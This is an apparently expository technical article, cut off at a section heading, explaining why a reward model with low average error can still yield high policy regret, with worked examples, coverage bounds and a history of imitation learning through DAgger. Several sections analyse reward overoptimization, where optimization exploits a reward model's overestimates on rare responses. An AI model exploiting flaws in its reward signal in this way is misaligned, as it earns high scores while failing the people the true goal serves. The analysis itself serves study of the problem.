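# Why low reward-model error does not guarantee low policy regret

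## Reward models, policies and the two ways of measuring failure

A reward model is a function, learned from data, that predicts how good an action is in a given situation. Engineers use reward models when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. For example, no formula defines how helpful a reply is, but people can judge examples of replies, and a statistical model can fit their judgments. An optimization algorithm then looks for behavior that scores well on the fitted function, which stands in for the real goal. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A chatbot is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

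The procedure therefore has two stages. A developer fits a reward model to data, then optimizes a policy against it. For large language models, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 is its best-known early product. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. The developer starts with a language model that already imitates human-written answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying from the model it started from (the *reference policy*). In one example from Liu, Shi and Sun, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another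 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer, and that choice is one data point for a reward model.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used the procedure for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company wanted engaging conversations, but engagement is a statistic of user behavior, which no training algorithm can differentiate. So annotators ranked the two responses in each pair by how engaging they were, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings and used its scores to guide the chat model's training. The team also filtered the pairs by differences in length and emoji count to keep the reward model from fitting these surface features instead of quality.

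Each stage has its own measure of failure. *Error* is the average gap between the reward model's predictions and the true rewards, over cases like those in its training data. *Regret* is how much less true reward the final policy earns than the best policy. Regret can be large even when error is small, and explaining why requires exact definitions of both.

### States, actions and returns

The general setting is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing environment. At each step, the environment is in some *state* s, the agent picks an *action* a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves at random to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, π(a | s). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement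 Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical treatment, where the state is the patient's condition and the action is the choice of medication.

The *return* is the sum of rewards along the way, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return.

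A policy influences the states it will meet later. A doctor who prescribes a strong drug early sees different patients a month on from one who waits. The *occupancy* of a policy records this influence. It is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits, with the same discounting as the return:

d(s, a; π) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a under π)

The factor 1 − γ makes the probabilities add up to one. Exchanging the order of the sums in the expected return gives a formula on which much of the later theory rests:

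J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of r(s, a) over (s, a) drawn from d(·; π)

The value of a policy is, up to a constant, the average reward over the cases that the policy brings about. Two policies in the same environment with the same reward function differ in value only because they bring about different cases.

### One prompt, one response

For language models, theorists mostly use a one-step version, the *contextual bandit*. A prompt x arrives from some distribution ρ, the policy produces a response y, a reward r(x, y) follows, and the episode ends. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, treat it as a Markov decision process with γ = 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. The value of a policy is then

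J(π) = E[r(x, y)], with x from ρ and y from π(· | x),

where E stands for the average.

A language model writes its response token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and each token could count as a separate action. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain why treating the whole response as one action loses little. The state is the text so far, and adding a token changes it in a completely predictable way, so the environment adds no randomness between the first token and the last. This simplification does make the set of actions enormous, since every possible string of tokens is one of them.

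The contextual bandit is also simpler because the policy does not influence which prompts arrive. Its occupancy is therefore ρ(x) π(y | x), and two policies can differ only in their responses, whereas in the full Markov decision process they can also differ in the states they reach.

### Learning rewards from scores and from comparisons

The simplest data for a reward model are numbers. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists human ratings, the outputs of automatic verifiers, and scores for essays or speech quality as examples. The natural method is regression, which chooses the function r̂ that minimizes the average squared difference between its predictions and the observed scores.

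People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. Turning such choices into rewards requires an assumption about how choices depend on rewards, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under this model, a person who sees responses y₁ and y₂ to prompt x prefers y₁ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

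where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The developer fits r̂ by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the function under which the recorded choices are most probable. In formulas, r̂ maximizes the sum of log σ(r̂(x, y₊) − r̂(x, y₋)) over all recorded pairs, with y₊ the preferred response and y₋ the other one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this pairwise formulation as the dominant one in current practice.

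The model gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, where people tend to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also leaves part of the reward undetermined. Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x does not change the differences between their rewards, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Comparisons therefore cannot establish whether all the responses to a prompt are good or all are bad, however many the developer collects.

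This shift does not affect the choice of policy, because it adds the same amount, the average of c(x) over prompts, to the value of every policy. But it does affect measured error, because two reward models that rank everything identically can differ greatly in absolute terms. Lee and colleagues therefore center both functions before comparing them, by subtracting from each reward the average reward for that prompt under the policy that generated the data.

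The main question was whether a developer who already has numeric scores should convert them into differences between pairs, as several teams do. The answer depends on the data. Taking differences cancels any error that shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, as when raters mark down every answer to a particular question. But it can also make the estimates noisier. For reward functions that are linear in known features, neither method is always better.

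### Error and regret in symbols

Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the learned one, and μ for the *training distribution*, the distribution of cases on which the developer trains the reward model and measures its error. Then

Error(r̂) = E_μ |r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)|,

where E_μ averages over prompts and responses drawn from μ. For a Markov decision process, s and a take the place of x and y, and after training on comparisons both functions should be centered. Many theorems use the squared difference instead. The square root of the average squared difference is never smaller than the average absolute difference, so a guarantee for the squared version carries over.

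Regret concerns the policy π̂ that comes out of the second stage:

Regret(π̂) = J(π⋆) − J(π̂),

where π⋆ is the best policy. Both values use the true reward r; the learned reward enters only through its influence on which π̂ the optimizer found. In work on learning by trial and error, the same word often means the total reward lost over the whole course of learning. Chen and colleagues call that quantity cumulative regret. Here regret always refers to the single policy at the end.

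Regret is also harder to measure than reward-model error. A developer can estimate the error by checking the reward model on held-out data. If the data are noisy scores, the squared difference overstates the squared error by the variance of the noise, but this excess is the same for every reward model and doesn't affect how they compare. If the data are pairs of responses, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends checking how often the reward model picks the preferred response, together with its calibration and its downstream effects. Estimating regret requires true rewards for the responses that π̂ produces, in order to estimate J(π̂), and those responses did not exist when the annotators labelled the data. It also requires J(π⋆), which is usually unknown.

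### Why error is enough in ordinary supervised learning

In most of machine learning, error is a sufficient measure of failure. For example, a hospital might train a classifier to detect fractures using some of its doctor-labeled X-ray images, then test it on the rest. If next year's images come from the same distribution, the error rate on the test images is an unbiased estimate of next year's error rate. This holds however the classifier works internally, and it holds because the classifier's outputs don't affect which patients come in.

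Sometimes the distribution changes, for instance when the hospital buys a new scanner. Statisticians call this *covariate shift* when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) presents the standard correction, which weights each training case according to how common it is in the new distribution.

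When a policy is trained against a reward model, the true reward of a given response stays the same, as in covariate shift, but the optimization itself produces the new distribution. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points to two causes: a new policy visits different states, and maximizing the expected return itself moves the cases away from the training distribution. Whereas a new scanner has no tendency to produce the images that the classifier gets wrong, the optimizer favors actions that r̂ scores highly, whether because they are good or because r̂ overrates them. The distribution on which the reward model has to be accurate therefore depends on the model's own mistakes, and nobody can sample from it before training ends.

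### Density ratios and coverage

The *density ratio* measures how far the policy's cases lie from the training data. It is the probability that the policy produces a case, divided by the probability of that case under the training distribution: d(s, a; π) / μ(s, a). If the prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use, the prompt probability ρ(x) cancels, and the ratio for a language model is π(y | x) / μ(y | x). A ratio of 5 means that the policy produces the case five times as often as it appears in the training data.

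Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses.

| Response | Probability in training data | True reward | Learned reward | Density ratio for a policy that always gives this response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 5 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 100 |

The error is 0.79 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0505. The learned reward ranks A first, so an optimizer that maximizes it will always give A, and the regret is zero. The largest mistake is on C, but it adds only 0.001 to the error because C makes up 1% of cases. Under a policy that always gives C, the same mistake would add 0.10, which is 100 times as much. This factor of 100 is the density ratio.

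*Coverage* summarizes these ratios for a whole policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues define the coefficient C(π) as the smallest number that no density ratio of π exceeds. It is never below 1, since the probabilities under the policy and under the training distribution both add up to one, and it equals 1 only if the two distributions are the same. The smaller the coefficient, the better the coverage. Two conditions on the data follow from it:

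- *Single-policy coverage* requires a small C(π) for one good policy, usually the best one. In the example this is the policy that always gives A, with C(π) = 1.27.
- *All-policy coverage* requires a small C(π) for every policy that the optimizer might choose. In the example the worst case is the policy that always gives C, so the coefficient is 100.

The technical literature also uses the names single-policy and all-policy concentrability, and Song and colleagues say global coverage for the condition on all policies.

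Single-policy coverage depends on which response is best, and the developer does not know that. If C were the best response in the example, the same data would give a single-policy coefficient of 100, as bad as the coefficient for all policies. The developer cannot tell from the training probabilities which case holds.

The largest ratio is a strict measure of coverage. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the average ratio over the policy's own responses. The two measures agree for a policy that always gives the same response. A policy that gives A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time has a largest ratio of 10 but an average ratio of only about 2, because most of its responses are common in the data. Subtracting 1 from this average gives the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

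For language models, the condition on all policies can't be met in practice unless something limits which policies the optimizer can choose. Song and colleagues note that the condition holds if the policy that generated the data gives every response to every prompt a probability of at least 1/C, where C is now the bound on the ratios. Because probabilities add up to one, this allows at most C responses to each prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different strings of ten tokens, so at least one of them must have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ or less. If the optimizer may choose any policy, including one that always produces that string, the coefficient for all policies is at least 10⁴⁷. Single-policy coverage can still hold with a small coefficient if the good responses appear often in the data.

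## How a small average error becomes a large regret

Regret compares the best policy with the one the optimizer returns. The reward model's errors on either policy's responses can affect regret, and neither policy has to produce responses in the same proportions as the training data. An upper bound on regret follows from a few lines of algebra, and a small change to the reward model shows that this bound is close to the best possible.

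### Splitting the regret

Take the one-step setting first. Write E_π for the average over prompts from ρ and responses from the policy π, and write Ĵ(π) = E_π[r̂(x, y)] for the value that π would have if the learned reward were the true one. The optimizer returns a policy π̂ that makes Ĵ as large as possible. Adding and subtracting Ĵ(π⋆) and Ĵ(π̂) leaves the regret unchanged:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

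The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy has a higher learned value than π̂. Dropping it gives

Regret(π̂) ≤ E_π⋆[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r].

The first term is the amount by which the reward model underrates the best policy's responses, on average. The second is the amount by which it overrates the responses of the policy it led to. Taking absolute values can only make both terms larger, so

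Regret(π̂) ≤ E_π⋆|r̂ − r| + E_π̂|r̂ − r|.

The same steps work for an imperfect optimizer. If training stops at a policy whose learned value is δ below the maximum, the middle bracket is at most δ, and the bound grows by δ. The steps also work when the objective includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Song and colleagues show that the penalty is the same under the true and learned rewards, so it cancels and the inequality holds for regret measured on the penalized objective.

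*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this decomposition for a choice among finitely many options to show that regret is at most twice the largest error on any option. A reward model within 0.01 of the truth on every response would therefore guarantee a regret of at most 0.02, whatever the training distribution. But supervised learning does not deliver accuracy on every response. Song and colleagues call such a guarantee unrealistic and describe accuracy on average over the data distribution as the best one could hope for. The difficulty is getting from that average to the two averages in the bound.

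### Changing the distribution

Multiply and divide each term of the average by μ(y | x), the probability of the response in the training data:

E_π|r̂ − r| = Σ ρ(x) π(y | x) |r̂ − r| = Σ ρ(x) μ(y | x) × [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)] × |r̂ − r|

Statisticians call this a change of measure. The factor in square brackets is the density ratio, which never exceeds the coverage coefficient C(π). Replacing each ratio by C(π) leaves the training error, so E_π|r̂ − r| ≤ C(π) × Error(r̂). Doing this for both policies gives

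Regret(π̂) ≤ [C(π⋆) + C(π̂)] × Error(r̂).

Single-policy coverage keeps C(π⋆) small, but nobody knows C(π̂) before training ends. A guarantee given in advance therefore needs all-policy coverage.

For squared error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality does the same work. It says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

E_π|r̂ − r| = E_μ[(π/μ) × |r̂ − r|] ≤ √E_μ[(π/μ)²] × √E_μ[(r̂ − r)²]

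The average of (π/μ)² over the training data equals the average of π/μ over the policy's own responses. Call that average ratio C_avg(π). The bound becomes

Regret(π̂) ≤ [√C_avg(π⋆) + √C_avg(π̂)] × RMSE(r̂),

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. An average ratio of 10,000 now multiplies the error by only 100. This is less of an improvement than it seems, because the root-mean-square error is much larger than the average absolute error when the mistakes fall on a few rare responses.

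Lee and colleagues prove a version for centered rewards, in which the errors on each prompt average to zero over the training data. Centering lets them subtract 1 from the ratio, and the regret is at most 2√(C − 1) times the root-mean-square error. To compute their C, they consider only responses that at least one function the learner might have fitted ranks first. They take the largest value of 1/μ(y | x) among these responses for each prompt, then average over prompts. Other responses can be arbitrarily rare without affecting the bound. But if a response that could be ranked first never appears in the data, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

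Song and colleagues have a factor of C where Lee and colleagues have √C, because Song and colleagues change the distribution for two responses at once, one from each policy. The combined ratio can then be as large as C², and its square root is C.

### A reward model with a tiny error and a large regret

An upper bound doesn't show that regret can get that large, but an example does. Suppose each prompt x has one bad response, y_bad(x), that almost never appears in the training data. The learned reward r̂ equals the true reward on all other responses, but on y_bad(x) it is slightly higher than the reward of the best response. A policy that maximizes r̂ then gives the bad response to every prompt, so its regret is the whole gap in true reward between the best policy and the bad one. The average error is the sum of that gap and the small margin, multiplied by the probability m of the bad response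 in the training data. If the bad response were ten times rarer, the error would fall to a tenth, but the regret would not change.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. One has a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores it correctly. The other has a true reward of 0 and a probability of 0.0001 in the training distribution, but the reward model gives it a score of 2.

- The average error is 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002.
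- The optimizer prefers a score of 2 to a score of 1 and always gives the worthless response. The regret is 1, the most it can be here.
- The density ratio of that policy is 1/0.0001 = 10,000.
- The error over the best policy's responses is 0, and the error over the chosen policy's responses is 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2, so the bound is 2.

The bound of 2 exceeds the regret of 1 because the derivation dropped the bracket. The bracket equals −1 here, since the learned value of the best policy is 1 lower than that of the chosen policy. Any score above 1 would lead to the same mistake. With a score of 1.001, the error falls to about 0.0001 and the bound to 1.001, while the regret stays at 1.

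Using squared error gives the same result. The root-mean-square error is √(0.0001 × 4) = 0.02 and the square root of the ratio is 100, so their product is again 2. Lee and colleagues' version gives about 4 because it applies the worst ratio to both policies.

The numbers change as follows when the worthless response becomes rarer and keeps its score of 2:

| Training probability of the worthless response | Average error | Density ratio | Bound | Regret |
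|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 10,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | none | 1 |

In the last row, the reward model is perfect on the training distribution, and the policy is as bad as possible.

Testing on held-out data is unlikely to reveal the problem. If a developer checks the reward model on 1,000 fresh samples from the training distribution, there is a 90% chance that none of them is the response with probability 0.0001, in which case the measured error is exactly zero. A lower error also doesn't mean a better policy. The earlier example with responses A, B and C had zero regret, even though its error was 0.0505, about 250 times as large as the error here.

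Song and colleagues construct a case where the reward model's error on one response grows while its average squared error shrinks. The response has probability 1/n⁴ under the reference policy, and the learned reward overrates it by n, so the average squared error is n²/n⁴ = 1/n². At n = 100, the reward model overrates the response by 100 points, yet its average squared error is 0.0001. They use this construction to study direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They show that the reward implied by the policy can be accurate on average even when the policy is arbitrarily far from the reference policy.

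### What full support buys

Suppose now that the training data give every response to every prompt a probability of at least m. Statisticians say that such a distribution has full support. No density ratio can exceed 1/m, whichever policy the optimizer picks, so

Regret(π̂) ≤ 2 × Error(r̂) / m.

If m is fixed, regret goes to zero as the error does. The guarantee therefore fails completely only when some responses have probability zero, or when m shrinks along with the error, as in the table. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) arrives at the same quantity for squared error. Its coverage coefficient bounds the error on a single case relative to the error on the training distribution. When the reward function stores a separate value for each case, the squared coefficient is one over the probability of the case.

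The guarantee can still be useless in practice. With a million equally likely responses, m is 0.000001, so to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 from this bound, the error must be at most 0.1 × 0.000001 / 2 = 0.00000005. That is roughly the spacing between neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1.

A tighter bound allows twice as much error. On each prompt, the regret is at most the error on the best response plus the error on the chosen one. If these are different responses, each adds at least m times its own error to the average, so their errors sum to at most Error/m. The required error is then 0.0000001, and it cannot be relaxed further. If one response is worth 1 and another is worth 0.9 but also receives a score of 1, the error is exactly 0.0000001, and an optimizer that chooses the second response has a regret of 0.1. A language model can give far more than a million different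 responses, which makes the required error even smaller.

### Why maximization picks out overestimates

If the worthless response in the worked example scored −2 instead of 2, the average error would be the same, because it depends only on the size of each mistake. But the optimizer would then give the good response, and the regret would be zero.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, state the asymmetry for any choice that someone makes by maximizing a stand-in f̂ for a true objective f. If z⋆ is the best choice and ẑ the one that maximizes f̂, then

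f(z⋆) − f(ẑ) ≤ min over z of {[f(z⋆) − f(z)] + [f(z) − f̂(z)]} + max over z of [f̂(z) − f(z)].

The first part takes a minimum, so it is small if the reward model does not badly underrate at least one nearly optimal choice. For example, if ten responses are about equally good and the model badly underrates nine of them, the tenth is enough to keep this part small. The second part takes a maximum, so it is small only if the model overrates no choice by much. One large overestimate can therefore cause a large regret, whereas underestimates matter only if they affect all the good choices.

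The bound holds with equality when two options are worth 0 and 1, the reward model gives both a score of 1, and the tie is broken in favor of the option worth 0.

The selection happens even if the reward model does not tend to overrate responses. Suppose that one response out of a million is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, and that the model's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. The average absolute error is then 0.2. The highest score among the worthless responses is about 1.2, and it beats the good response's score about four times in five. The highest score is biased upward because the optimizer selected it for being high, even though each score is unbiased on its own. Buckman and colleagues connect this to the "optimizer's curse", a term from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler, and argue that real tasks tend to be similar, with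 an enormous number of bad policies, few good ones and too little data to evaluate most of them. In such tasks, a policy selected because of an overestimate is probably a bad one.

Underestimating the best option also causes regret. In an example from the 2023 monograph, one option always gives a reward of 1/2, while a second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A learner tries each once, then always chooses the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the second option gives 0 on its only trial, so the learner never tries it again and loses an average of 1/4 in every later round. In that setting, the learner corrects its overestimates because choosing an overrated option produces new observations. A fixed reward model receives no new observations, so its overestimates persist too.

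A KL penalty of weight β holds the policy near the reference policy and makes the selection gradual. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r̂/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. In the worked example, with training data from the reference policy, the probability of the worthless response rises from 0.0001 to only 0.0003 at β = 1, but to 0.69 at β = 0.1 and above 0.9999 at β = 0.05. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that a small prediction error under the reference distribution does not by itself control the value of the resulting policy, because the exponential weights can amplify mild errors where rewards are large.

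During training, the policy gradually moves toward such responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes overoptimization as a distribution shift of this kind. Overoptimization occurs when further optimization makes the policy worse by the true reward.

### Many steps with known dynamics

The argument carries over to a Markov decision process if the dynamics are known, meaning that the optimizer can work out correctly which states each policy will reach and only the rewards come from a learned model. The formula that expresses a policy's value through its occupancy then holds for the learned reward as well as the true one, so the gap between J(π) and Ĵ(π) is 1/(1 − γ) times the average of r − r̂ over the cases that the policy visits. The same three brackets and the same change of measure give

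Regret(π̂) ≤ [C(π⋆) + C(π̂)] / (1 − γ) × Error(r̂),

where the density ratios now compare occupancies with the training distribution. Buckman and colleagues prove a more general identity, in which the error in a policy's value is the sum of one-step errors over the states it visits. It also covers dynamics that the learner must estimate from data, which add errors of their own.

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies the bound by 100, but returns also scale by that factor. The density ratios are the greater problem because they can multiply from step to step. Suppose the policy that collected the data takes a certain action one time in ten, and the agent can reach one state only by taking that action in each of the first ten steps. Once there, it stays forever. A policy that always takes the action visits the state 10¹⁰ times as often as the training data do.

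Suppose the state and the ten steps toward it all earn 0 per step, while an agent that avoids the state can earn 1 per step, for a return of 100. A reward model that gives the state 1.2 per step and is correct everywhere else has an average error of about 0.0000000001. But the learned return for going to the state is about 108, so the optimizer picks a policy that goes there. That policy's true return is 0, so its regret is 100. The state is rare in the data because reaching it takes a particular sequence of actions, though none of those actions is rare on its own.

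### A claim about the worst reward model

These examples show that when some responses are rare in the training distribution, a reward model can have a tiny average error and still lead to large regret. They do not show that this is true of most reward models with that error, because in each example the model is wrong where it increases regret the most.

Mistakes without such a pattern are much less dangerous. In the earlier example of a million responses, of which one is worth 1, if the standard deviation of the independent errors is reduced from 0.25 to 0.1, the average absolute error falls to 0.08. The highest score among the worthless responses is then about 0.5, so the good response almost always scores highest. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 in the worst case required an error of 0.0000001, which is nearly a million times smaller.

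The construction also requires a reward model that can be wrong on one response and right on all the others. A table that stores a separate reward for each response can do this, but a more restricted class of functions may not be able to. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, described by the feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a reward that is linear in these features. The training data contain only the first two responses, so the density ratio for the third is infinite. But the third vector is twice the second minus the first, so its reward must be twice the second reward minus the first. The first two rewards are 10 and 5.5, which makes the third 1. A linear reward model that is within 0.01 of the true reward on each of the first two responses is therefore within 0.03 on the third.

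This protection depends on realizability, the assumption that the true reward belongs to the class. If the true reward is not linear, the same extrapolation can be wrong by any amount, and we cannot detect the error from data on the first two responses. A neural network is neither a table nor a linear function of known features, so we need experiments to find out how closely its mistakes resemble the worst case.

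## Imitation learning and compounding error, from 1988 to now

Researchers first encountered the gap between training error and performance in *imitation learning*, which fits a policy to predict an expert's actions and needs no reward model. The simplest method, *behavior cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning with the states the expert visited as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. The training distribution is therefore the expert's occupancy. When the learned policy runs, it visits states according to its own occupancy, and its performance depends on the mistakes it makes in those states.

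### Learning to drive by watching

Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network used a coarse camera image and laser range readings to choose among 45 turn curvatures. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes. On new simulated scenes it came within two units of the correct curvature about 90% of the time, and it drove the van along a 400-meter path through woods at half a meter per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions while a person drove, but he foresaw that a network trained only on accurate driving would get no examples of how to return to the center of the road after a mistake.

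Two years later, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau trained the network on a human driver. The input was the latest camera image and the label was the driver's current steering direction. Because the driver kept to the middle of the road, the data contained no views from a van that had drifted toward the edge. Pomerleau created these views by using software to shift each image by up to 1.25 meters and rotate it by up to 6 degrees, which gave 14 extra views per image. For each one, a simple steering model calculated the direction that would bring the van back to the driver's line. About five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour was then enough training for the network to drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

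In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau explains that he had also considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose. This was impractical, partly because someone would have had to turn off learning whenever the driver steered away from the center. Shifted images avoided the problem because perspective geometry predicts what a displaced camera would see, but it does not predict other rare events. According to *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a typical four-minute training run includes few if any passing cars, and the network could steer erratically when one appeared.

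### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) showed how fast such failures can grow with the length of the task. Take a task of T steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a deterministic expert. Let e be the probability that the learned policy disagrees with the expert, averaged over the T steps and measured on states the expert visits. Regret here is measured against the expert, who need not be optimal.

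Let the expert and the learned policy start in the same state and face the same chance events. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states. The probabilities of disagreement at the individual steps add up to Te, so the probability of at least one disagreement is at most Te. If there is none, both earn the same return. If there is one, the learned policy loses at most T, the largest possible return. Hence

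Regret ≤ Te × T = T²e.

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, we would expect Te = 1 mistake in the whole run if this were ordinary supervised learning. The bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the entire return, so it guarantees nothing.

A simple fork shows that the loss can be this large. The left branch earns 1 per step, the right branch earns 0, and neither leads back to the other. The expert goes left. The learned policy goes right but agrees with the expert on the other 99 of the 100 states on the expert's route, so e = 0.01 and its regret is 100. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from the earlier paper in which the extra cost is also exactly T²e if the expert's own cost is zero.

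Spreading the errors out helps only somewhat. Suppose the policy errs with probability 0.01 at every step and its first error takes it off the road for good. It stays on the road for all 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and its expected regret is about 37. Lowering the error probability to 0.001 reduces the regret to 4.9, but doubling the task to 200 steps then raises it to 18.8, nearly four times as much.

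Mistakes can compound even when they are reversible. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Kääriäinen gave in 2006, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training the model sees the correct previous item and errs with probability e, but in use it sees its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4e) + 1/2,

or about 29 for e = 0.01 and T = 100. This is what happens in a sequence of two symbols if one mistake makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake cancels it.

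Testing a policy on held-out expert data does not reveal compounding error. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a linear rule that learned to steer in a racing game from screen images. The cloned policy failed three or four times per lap, and more demonstrations did not help. A small steering error produced an image unlike those in the training data, on which the next error was more likely. Overfitting was not the cause, since error on held-out images was close to training error, and a linear rule later proved good enough for the track. Bagnell adds that T should stand for the number of steps over which one mistake can still matter, which may be much smaller than the number of decisions in the task.

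### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

One of Ross and Bagnell's remedies was to train a separate policy for each step. The first policy imitates the expert's first action, the second imitates the expert's action in the states the first policy reaches, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on the same distribution of states it will later face. But a game controller that makes five steering decisions a second would need 100 policies for 20 seconds of driving.

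Ross and colleagues replaced this with an algorithm that trains a single policy. They called it DAgger, for "dataset aggregation", and presented it at a conference in 2011. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits a first policy to the recorded states and actions.
2. The current policy performs the task and reaches states of its own.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action that they would have taken there. The system records the label without carrying it out.
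4. The learner adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and fits the next policy to the whole collection.
5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also control some steps, because poor policies may mostly visit states that better policies never reach.

The guarantee rests on two arguments. Suppose first that a policy disagrees with the expert with probability e on the states that *it* visits, and that one wrong action costs at most u if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now compare two runs, one in which the learned policy acts for t steps before the expert takes over, and one in which it acts for t − 1. The runs differ in a single action, at a state that the learned policy itself has reached. That action costs at most u, and only if the two disagree. Adding up these differences over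 all T steps gives

Regret ≤ uTe.

If a driver can repair any single mistake with a penalty of 2, then u = 2, and the bound for e = 0.01 and T = 100 is 2. At the fork, even the expert cannot repair a wrong turn, so u = 100 and the bound is 100 again. The condition that u is small is called *recoverability*. Without it, DAgger has no better guarantee than behavior cloning.

The remaining step is to show that DAgger finds a policy with a small error on its own states. In each round, the learner commits to a policy and then observes its loss on the states it reached. If the loss is bounded and strongly convex, refitting to all past data is a *no-regret* strategy, which means the average loss over the rounds approaches e_N, the loss of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average, so its error on its own states is close to e_N. Ross and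 colleagues conclude that about uT rounds, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a regret of at most uTe_N plus a constant. This version assumes unlimited runs per round and a loss that is never smaller than the rate of disagreement. With a fixed number of runs per round, their proof requires a number of rounds proportional to u²T².

The term e_N is small only if some policy in the learner's class imitates the expert well on the whole collection of states, which becomes harder as the collection grows more varied.

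Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off anywhere. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps because the expert's laps were all alike. A method from the 2010 paper that mixes policies still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, while DAgger's policy no longer fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planner. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario often got stuck in front of one, a position missing from the data. DAgger's policies also got stuck there, but the planner then labelled that position, and Mario learned to get free.

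The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue. Accuracy rose from 83.6% with behavior cloning to 85.5% with DAgger. The learner's earlier guesses affect only a small part of each input, so they cannot change the input distribution much.

### When behavior cloning avoids quadratic growth

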